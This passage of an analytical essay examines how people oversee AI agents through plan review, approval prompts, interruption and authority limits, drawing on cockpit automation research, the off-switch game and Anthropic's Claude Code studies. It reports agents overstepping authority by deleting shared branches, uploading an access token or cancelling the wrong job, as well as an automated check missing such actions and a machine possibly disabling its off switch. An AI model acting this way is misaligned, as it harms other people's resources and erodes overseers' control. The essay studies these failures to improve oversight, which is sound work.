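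*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users had little influence over the quality of an agent's plan after their first prompt, and often felt trapped while the agent carried out a poor one. It recommends letting users review the plan before the agent starts, and letting them pause, stop or undo the work after that.

But users also find plans tiring to read. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that planning can make a task clearer while adding to the user's mental load, and that people can misjudge incorrect plans that look plausible. *Plover* (2026) reports an early study of six people using an agent that operated a computer through its screen. One participant found it hard to compare a revised plan with the original, partly because the step numbers had changed. Another found the agent so slow that they would rather have taken over. The researchers then proposed adding a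 short summary of each revision and letting users edit one step without regenerating the whole plan. The study is too small to establish how common these problems are, but it shows that a visible plan can still be hard to check.

### Does the displayed goal drive the action?

Showing a goal is different from explaining an action. If the agent shows "You want to free up disk space," the user can compare that with what she actually wants. If it says "I deleted this folder because nobody had opened it for a year," she may be able to check when someone last opened the folder, but not whether that was the agent's reason. The helicopter's buttons showed inferred tasks without explaining them, so a pilot could see that the associate had inferred he was responding to an enemy, but not which evidence had led to that conclusion.

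A goal display can also be wrong in two ways. The agent may have misunderstood the user, and she can correct that. Or the agent may be acting on a different goal from the one displayed, so she could approve the displayed goal and still get something else.

The second problem was minor in the cockpit aids. The helicopter's buttons showed the inferred tasks that the software used to choose displays. They showed only the most important tasks, while the software took account of all the active ones. But if a button showed the wrong task, the software was very probably using that wrong task too.

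A language model has no comparable list of tasks that necessarily controls what it does. When it restates a goal, the restatement can influence its later actions, but so can the original request, the files it reads and everything else in the conversation. An agent could therefore write that it will archive a folder and then delete the folder instead.

Kumar and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. In early experiments, they gave one agent instructions for both planning and carrying out the work. It sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning, or change the plan when it was supposed to be following it. They solved this by using two agents with different tools. The planning agent couldn't edit the spreadsheet, and the second agent could read the plan but not rewrite it. This makes it more likely that the second agent works from the plan the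 user approved, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

An agent that follows a plan still has to interpret it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit a plan before an agent turned each main step into a specific action and filled in the details. Even if a step such as "archive the old project folder" is exactly what the user wants, the agent can still choose the wrong folder when it fills in the location. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) found that agents often wrote plans at the wrong level of detail, which left other agents to interpret the steps and sometimes fail.

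One way to test whether a stated goal affects an agent's actions is to change it. Participants in that study edited messages between agents 24 times over eight sessions, and some of the edits were similar tests, changing the plan to see whether the agents would do better. A more systematic test could run the folder task many times, changing only the stated goal from "delete" to "archive". If the agent still deleted the files in a tenth of the runs, the user would know not to rely on the display.

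Passing this test would show that the stated goal influences the agent, but not that it is the only influence. An agent might respond correctly to the edit and still favour the fastest method, without mentioning that in its plan. Kumar and colleagues studied how people exchanged information with the agent, what they produced and how they felt about the tool. They did not set out to test whether the stated goal influences the agent, or whether anything else does.

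Progress lists have a related weakness. In Plan Mode, the agent that edits the spreadsheet also marks each step as done, so the user is relying on its account of its own work. The AgendaManager judged progress from the simulated aircraft's altitude, speed and other data. If the pilot had acknowledged an instruction to slow down but the aircraft was still too fast, the screen showed the problem. An agent's progress list could likewise mark the folder as archived only after separate software had found the files in the archive.

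## Does approving each action keep the user in control?

An agent may not follow the plan it shows, so a designer may want the user to control its actions directly. Researchers who study how people work with automation distinguish two ways to do this. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to agree. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the person stops it.

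The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate changed displays by exception, and its designers planned to let pilots require consent for some tasks, such as reporting an enemy sighting. An AI agent works by consent when it shows an approval prompt ("Delete these 212 files?"), and by exception when it announces that it is archiving the 2023 folder and carries on unless the user objects.

When each action needs the user's consent, nothing happens if she does nothing, which makes this approach look safer. It protects her only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one when the prompt appears.

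### What airline pilots agreed to

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether airline pilots would notice conflicts when approving what the automation proposed to do. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, the instructions air traffic controllers give to crews. Every descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse or stop the proposed action.

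*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) separates goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in a way the pilot doesn't want.

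Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

According to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), when a pilot changes the landing runway in a 757's flight computer, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the pilot to meet the restrictions, and pilots often don't notice that they are gone. Similarly, the woman could approve a command that moves the project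 folder to the archive but also deletes the links her colleagues use to open it.

Olson also reports figures from a 1999 simulator study that is very probably the same experiment. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots were worse at noticing an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude when software loaded the clearances automatically. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to respond or tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly thought was faulty.

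Experience didn't reliably help pilots detect inappropriate behaviour. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to detect it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training and hadn't yet learned enough on the job to compensate. The study had 30 pilots, so the groups must have been small and this result could be chance. Olson also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in automation. The second link is surprising because a suspicious pilot might be expected to check more carefully, though suspicion doesn't tell him where to look.

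Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. According to Olson, research on crews indicates that the second pilot catches relatively few errors when confirming the first pilot's entries, because both understand the situation in much the same way. He expects pilots who can't judge an automated action to accept it blindly or to interfere when it was right.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a variant of the assistance game to work out when a machine should let a person veto its actions. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The third option is in effect an approval prompt. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability for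 each possible value.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the project folder permanently. With the earlier numbers, there is an 80% chance that deletion is worth 10 to the woman and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, so acting at once yields 2 on average. If the agent waits for her approval and she always decides correctly, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she stops the bad deletions.

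A clarifying question would be worth more, 10 before the deduction for asking it, because the agent can then archive the files if she prefers that. A veto only prevents the deletion, so her folder is still full and she has to give another instruction.

The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the machine's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person approves an action worth U. In the folder case, Δ is 8 − 2 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always approves good actions and stops bad ones. Under that condition, Δ is positive whenever the machine's beliefs allow for the action being either good or bad, however confident it is. An agent that was 99% sure about the folder would still gain 0.3 by waiting.

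This result holds only if the person's decision is related to the value of the action. Suppose the woman approves 97% of prompts at random without reading them. The agent carries out 97% of both the good and the bad deletions, so the average result is 0.97 × 2 = 1.94. That is slightly worse than having no prompts, even before counting the time she spends clicking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, which turns the machine off but gives no information about whether it should have been turned off.

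They also work out the case in which the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess, and π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the machine would lose by waiting if the person overruled it at random. The first term has to make up for that loss. It is large when the machine is very unsure and the person's approval depends strongly on the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and he can't judge its driving.

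In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve this by making the machine less sure of itself. Too much uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with another source of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

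The assumption that the person knows U is also strong. A user who sees "Delete these 212 files?" may have little idea what the files contain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who can't see the whole situation.

### How many dangerous commands did reviewers catch?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users with this kind of veto over the company's coding agent approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw.

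A rate that high doesn't prove the reviewers were careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most were probably safe and routine. Judging the reviewers requires knowing which commands they should have rejected.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

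Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six commands that the check had allowed, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of about half a percentage point.

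The table applies these rates to the folder example. It is only an illustration, because the payoffs are invented and the rates come from other commands.

| Reviewer | Good actions approved | Bad actions stopped | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Approves 97% at random | 97% | 3% | 1.9 |
| Catches as many as the average tester | 100% | 13.6% | 2.8 |
| Catches as many as the automated check | 100% | 89% | 7.3 |
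| The same check, if it also blocks a tenth of good actions | 90% | 89% | 6.5 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 8.0 |

If the reviewer catches as many bad actions as the average tester, waiting yields 8 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30, or about 2.8, which is only 0.8 more than acting without a prompt. If reading the prompt is as much trouble for the woman as answering a question was in the earlier example, where it counted as a loss of 1, the agent would do better not to show it.

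The fifth row is included because Anthropic's experiment gives no rate for harmless commands that the automated check blocked by mistake. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. A mistaken block may also do little harm, since the agent can often find another way to do the job.

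The testers' behaviour doesn't fit a common model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect reviewer who approves an action of value U with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. However large β is, this reviewer approves a harmful action less than half the time, whereas the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The formula describes someone who weighs up each action and sometimes gets it wrong, but many of the testers probably weren't weighing up the actions at all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) avoids this problem by allowing for any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

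Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the automated check's rate stayed level. This looks like habit or fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, since testers missed about five in six of the commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts might therefore help less than hoped.

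Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made detection easier. The rate for ordinary users could be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to approach the automated check's.

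Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users were doing real work, which partly answers the objection about the testers. But they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

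Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had at least one rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Oppermann had found that people rarely customize software, but they seem willing to when the default keeps interrupting them.

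### Do people review plans more carefully?

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

Users may well read plans more carefully than separate prompts, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't establish that, because a user can reject a plan over any one of the many decisions in it. Suppose she objects to 3% of steps, whether they appear in a plan or in separate prompts. She would then reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without reading them any more carefully.

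People also reject plans for reasons other than catching mistakes. Rejecting a plan before the agent has done any work is a convenient way to ask for a different approach or add something the user forgot. Refusing a single command halfway through a job is more disruptive.

More importantly, a high rejection rate is useful only if people reject the right plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would match Anthropic's figure. To find out how well people review plans, researchers could plant faults in some, as Anthropic did with commands. They would then need to count both the faults users caught and the sound plans they rejected.

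The evidence from cockpit research is mixed. In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots detected conflicts in the goal better than conflicts in how the automation carried it out, and a plan shows the user the goal. But Olson also describes a study of a flight-planning aid in which pilots often followed risky suggestions when the aid had failed to consider where hazardous weather was heading. Those pilots had a plan to review, but the problem was something the plan left out.

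Even a user who reviews the plan carefully could miss a harmful action. The agent might archive the right folder with a command that also deletes the links to it, and the plan wouldn't mention the deletion. This is the kind of conflict the airline pilots were most likely to miss. Someone or something still has to check the individual actions.

### Watching and interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to move from approving each action towards letting it act unless they intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the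 agent starts work until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and turning off approval prompts should lead to more interruptions, because users can no longer object by refusing an action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred less approval from the start.

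Many interruptions were for reasons other than preventing harm. Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

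The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included collecting test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%), and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). Nearly half of the stops, those to offer a choice or clarify a request, were about what the user wanted, while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

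Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. Here too, Claude classified the data, and the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. These stops also don't protect users when the agent is overconfident.

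Management by exception works only if the user can notice a problem, understand it, and stop it in time. Olson describes two airline accidents in which the crews couldn't do this. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a crew entered "R" into the flight computer for the navigation point Rozo. In the computer's database, "R" was a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise, and the aircraft hit the ground. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, a copilot accidentally engaged a mode in which the autopilot commanded a climb. The pilots kept trying to land without understanding what was opposing them, and they couldn't override the autopilot by pushing against the controls. The crash killed 264 people.

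An AI agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can read the command. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a user could watch them in full. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch all of that.

Interrupting late is still useful if the user can undo what the agent has done. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, and Claude classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for consent only before irreversible actions would prompt the user about once every 125 actions. The testers caught few dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts, so people might not read rare prompts more carefully.

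Anthropic argues that policymakers shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its August experiment and the study of airline pilots both support this. But the February figures don't establish that watching works better, since they measure how often users interrupted, not how many harmful actions they stopped or missed. Researchers could test this by planting a simulated dangerous action in sessions that run without approval, then recording whether the user interrupts before it finishes.

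## Who decides what an assistant may do on its own?

Approval prompts and live monitoring both leave the user to judge each action as it comes up. She can also set some limits beforehand on what the agent may do without her. To do this, she has to separate what she wants done from what the agent is allowed to do.

For example, when the woman with the project folder wants more disk space, the agent still has no authority to empty a colleague's folder. More evidence about her goal wouldn't give it that authority, and neither would asking her, because the folder belongs to her colleague.

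Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this kind of authority a mandate. A mandate sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. Ferreira separates the mandate from the power to shut the agent down. For example, when a software company runs an agent for a customer who holds the mandate, the customer can withdraw her permission, but the company controls whether the agent is shut down. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that agents built this way behave better.

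The distinction is easy to add to the decision rules from earlier sections. Let A be the set of actions that the agent has permission to take. The agent then chooses

the action a in A with the highest E[U(a)]

where U(a) is what the action is worth to the user and E is the average over the agent's beliefs about her goal. Learning more about her goal changes the expected values, but it doesn't add anything to A. Only someone with the right to give permission can do that.

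A designer could instead leave every action available and penalise those the user hasn't authorised. The agent would then take an unauthorised action whenever it estimated that the benefit outweighed the penalty, which is a problem if it tends to overestimate benefits.

### Who sends the spot report?

The designers of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate planned to use both a fixed list and a penalty when the software divided tasks between the crew and itself. Pilots would approve in advance the permitted divisions of each task, which Miller calls "legal". For the spot report, which tells others about an enemy sighting, the copilot could do the task alone, the automation could prepare the report for the copilot's final approval, or the automation could handle it alone.

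Pilots could also mark one approved option as strongly preferred. The software had to choose from the approved list, but it could pass over the preferred option if another saved the crew enough work.

The table shows how this might work. It uses invented penalties for workload and adds 3 points for going against the crew's preference. The option with the lowest total is best. In this example, the crew prefers the copilot to send the report and hasn't approved the automation sending it alone.

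| Who sends the report | Approved? | Quiet flight | Under fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| Automation, with the copilot's approval | Yes | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Automation alone | No | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In quiet flight, the software leaves the report to the copilot. Under fire, it prepares the report for the copilot to approve, even though the crew would prefer otherwise. Sending the report without approval would score 3 points better, but the software can't consider that option, so the crew knows that a person will check every report before it leaves the helicopter. The limit applies however sure the software is that the crew has met an enemy and needs to report it.

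The 1998 simulation did not include this part of the design, so it can't show whether crews would have approved sensible lists or whether they would have regretted them in flight.

The pilots in the simulation could withdraw permission by turning off display behaviours on a settings page. This stopped the software from acting on its inference about what a pilot was doing, whether or not the inference was correct. To correct the inference itself, the pilot used the four buttons that showed the inferred tasks.

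A pilot might need the settings page even when the software had inferred his task correctly. Suppose he is responding to an enemy, as the software inferred, but wants to keep the page he is looking at. If he had only the buttons, he would have to enter a false task to get the display he wanted. With the settings page, he can turn off automatic page selection, but he then loses it for every other task too. The approved divisions of tasks were more precise, because the crew could let the software act on its own for one task but not for another.

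### Contracts between the pilot and the computer

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project built on the American helicopter work and gave pilots a more detailed way to set limits. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper presented in April 2002, describe its system for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT. For each task or group of related tasks, the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer, a term the designers borrowed from aircrews in air defence. The contract sets one of six levels of autonomy:

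| Level | What the computer may do | The pilot's authority | What the computer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Commanded | Nothing | Full | Nothing |
| 1. At Call | Advise, only if the pilot asks | Full | Advice on request |
| 2. Advisory | Advise | Accepts advice | Advice |
| 3. In Support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Accepts advice and authorises action | Advice, the action taken, and any failure |
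| 4. Direct Support | Take the action it has advised, unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke the action | The action taken and any failure |
| 5. Automatic | Act with full autonomy | Can interrupt | Whether it is on, any failure, and performance only if required |

Level 3, In Support, is management by consent, so the computer takes no action if the pilot says nothing. At level 4, Direct Support, the computer goes ahead unless the pilot objects, which is management by exception. Because the contract settles in advance what the pilot's silence means, the computer doesn't have to work it out during the flight.

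Pilots can set default levels, choose levels while planning a flight, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen, or controls on the stick and throttle. They can also agree to a contract that lets the computer change a level by itself. Taylor and colleagues give the example of releasing chaff, which confuses enemy radar. The default is Automatic, but if less than 30% of the chaff remains, for instance, the computer may drop to level 4, 2 or 0. The contract doesn't allow levels 3 or 1, and they don't explain why. The screen shows the permitted levels, and the conditions for a change are stored where someone can inspect them.

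This rule is fixed, but it adapts to the situation without requiring the computer to guess what the pilot would agree to. The pilot has already decided what should happen at a given level of chaff, so the computer only has to measure how much is left.

Contracts were also meant to help when a pilot can't respond at all. Since the late 1980s, researchers had considered a "safety net" that would take over temporarily if a pilot blacked out under high acceleration or became badly disoriented. By the US Air Force's figures, disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the service's most serious mishaps between 1991 and 2000, and for 60 deaths. But pilots doubted the reliability of a safety net, and Taylor and colleagues report that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

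A contract allows the pilot to consent while he still can. For a pilot who knows he is disoriented but can't overcome it, Taylor and colleagues propose raising flight-control recovery from In Support to Direct Support (level 4). If he has blacked out, he can't revoke the computer's actions, so at level 4 it has almost the same freedom as at level 5. Its authority then comes entirely from what he agreed to before the flight.

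The scheme seems weaker for a pilot who doesn't realise that he is disoriented, which the paper describes as the most dangerous case. Taylor and colleagues suggest raising the ground-collision avoidance system only from Advisory to In Support. The computer would warn the pilot but wait for his authorisation, although he might trust his own senses more than the warning. They want to keep him involved because he may know something about the tactical situation that the computer doesn't. This is reasonable, but if he is wrong about which way the aircraft is heading, the limit preserves his authority but makes him less safe.

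Taylor and colleagues worked through the disorientation cases on paper, using a storyboard of a mission. The project's demonstration at Farnborough in March 2001 had instead shown the technology helping a busy pilot respond to a sudden threat. The paper therefore explains how contracts would work but doesn't show whether pilots would choose good ones.

### Why the cockpit designers kept the pilot in charge

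According to Miller and Dorneich, cockpit associate systems could change screens and, if the operator permitted it, also act on communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons. Designers wanted the operator to authorise such actions whenever feasible, whether on the ground, during the mission or just before the software acted.

One practical reason was that pilots, as Miller and Dorneich recall, were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control it or at least override it. Highly trained people dislike losing control in dangerous situations, which is also when they most need help. The people who built the systems were well placed to notice this reluctance, since pilots who refused to use an aid would have caused them trouble.

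They also give a moral reason. If the pilot is responsible for what the aircraft does, he must have final authority over it. He doesn't have to approve every action, and Miller and Dorneich say designers found ways to leave pilots in charge without making them control each one. But he needs to know what he has authorised and be able to change it. A user responsible for her colleagues' files is in a similar position. It would be unfair to blame her for a deletion she neither requested nor had any chance to prevent.

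Miller and Dorneich also claim that the laws of war require a human to make the final decision to authorise force. They cite no treaty or other legal source, so the claim is better evidence of what cockpit designers believed than of what the law requires. They add that an automated system could cause legal problems by reducing the human's control over the information he uses to decide.

That last point also applies well beyond weapons. An agent that asks permission to delete "212 old drafts" has already chosen how to describe the files, and the user may agree only because of that description. She still has the formal authority to refuse, but the agent has influenced how she uses it.

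### What developers' written rules permit

AI developers now write rules about authority for their agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) ranks instructions by source. Its own fundamental rules come first, then OpenAI's system-level instructions, then the application developer's, then the user's, and finally guidelines. Text in a file or from a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. If a document in the old project folder contains the sentence "Delete this folder when finished", the agent should treat it as information, not an order.

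This ranking determines whose instruction takes priority, but not how much an instruction permits. OpenAI gives an example much like the project folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes an agent that fills in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its side effects.

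Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March 2026, describes a stricter presumption. An automated check reviews the coding agent's actions before they run, and under its rules "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

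OpenAI's wording lets the agent judge which details it can safely fill in, whereas Anthropic's requires evidence of permission. The practical difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's document guides the model that does the work, while Anthropic's rule guides a second model that reviews the first one's actions.

Anthropic's check also exempts some actions, so Claude Code can read and search files, or edit files inside the user's project, without review. If the presumption applied to those actions too, the agent could hardly work, since a request to fix a bug leaves it to choose nearly every line it changes. Anthropic allows the edits partly because users can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

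OpenAI's document also says that users can override some default rules only explicitly, while context is enough to override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI applies this distinction to the model's instructions, but a designer could also apply it to actions. An assistant could then choose a file name based on a hint, but would need the user's explicit instruction to delete something permanently.

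These documents describe what the developers want. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so a user can't tell from the rules how an agent will behave.

### The case of "cancel my job"

In one case Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent, "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed its check to block this, because that job might not be the one the user meant and might belong to someone else.

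Those two risks need different treatment. The ask-or-act rule can handle the first, uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which job the user wants cancelled, and that she would lose 10 units from a wrong cancellation and 1 from having to answer a question. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent should go ahead. But this calculation counts only her losses. If the wrong job belongs to a colleague, he would bear the loss without having agreed to the risk, and she has no authority to accept it for him.

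The agent could look up who owns the job, but that wouldn't improve the check, because Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. It also removes the results of searches and other tools, since these might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the check can't distinguish a job number that came from a search from one the agent made up.

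The check might therefore block a correct cancellation. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. The agent could also ask her which job she means. If she answers with the job's name, the check can compare the action with her message. The agent then no longer has to guess which job she means, although her answer doesn't prove that the job is hers.

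### How the check misreads consent

An overeager action serves the user's apparent goal but goes beyond what she authorised. Anthropic's examples include using a password or access key that the agent happened to find and deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic distinguishes this from an honest mistake, such as an agent thinking that a shared resource is its own. Anthropic also guards against hostile instructions hidden in files and against a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it says it doesn't currently see the latter in practice.

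Overeagerness is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Anthropic describes cases in which an agent deleted branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls all of these overeager, but says that the agent deleted the branches after misinterpreting an instruction. The user may have meant only the branches on his own computer. If so, the agent both misunderstood his goal and exceeded its authority, and a clarifying question would have prevented both errors.

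The check works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and 52 real overeager actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
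| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through more of the actions the check is supposed to stop. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions may also make Anthropic's check look better than it is, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed wouldn't be in the set, and those may be harder for a model to detect too. In the later experiment with paid testers, the check stopped 89% of the planted commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous, and there was probably less that could be mistaken for consent.

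In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The check could treat this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, even though the user hadn't mentioned it. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions but found no solution that did more good than harm.

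These errors are understandable, because people do give permission indirectly. Depending on the team's habits, someone who asks a colleague to clean up a set of changes may well expect him to overwrite some history. The check has little information about those habits.

It can also become unclear who authorized an action when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in the place where it would normally find the user's. If the first agent decided on its own to delete some files, that decision now looks like an order from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case something the agent read has misled it. In Ferreira's terms, the first agent is the "delegator", while the user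 remains the "principal" on whose behalf both agents act.

### Fixed limits or judgement?

A designer can forbid an agent from taking certain actions, whatever the user seems to want, or let the agent judge whether the user has agreed to them. If the limits are fixed, the user can read them beforehand and know what the agent won't do. But a rule against deleting files would stop the agent even when the user has written, "Delete the 2023 folder permanently." An agent that uses judgement could follow that instruction, but it might also delete the folder when the user had only asked it to clear the folder out.

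Anthropic came close to testing this disagreement with a version of its check that was given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest overeager actions, since there was no consent to misread, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for this version, so it is unclear how large either effect was.

More context didn't always make the check more accurate either. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the results from its tools, the check did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision.

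How strict a limit should be depends partly on how common overeager actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is overeager. In every 10,000 actions, using the fast filter alone would stop about one more overeager action but add about 810 mistaken blocks. A mistaken block usually means only a retry, and losing a database might be worse than 810 retries. For most work, though, users would probably find this many interruptions unbearable. Many of Claude Code's users have already shown that they will switch off checks that interrupt them too often, which leaves them without the protection.

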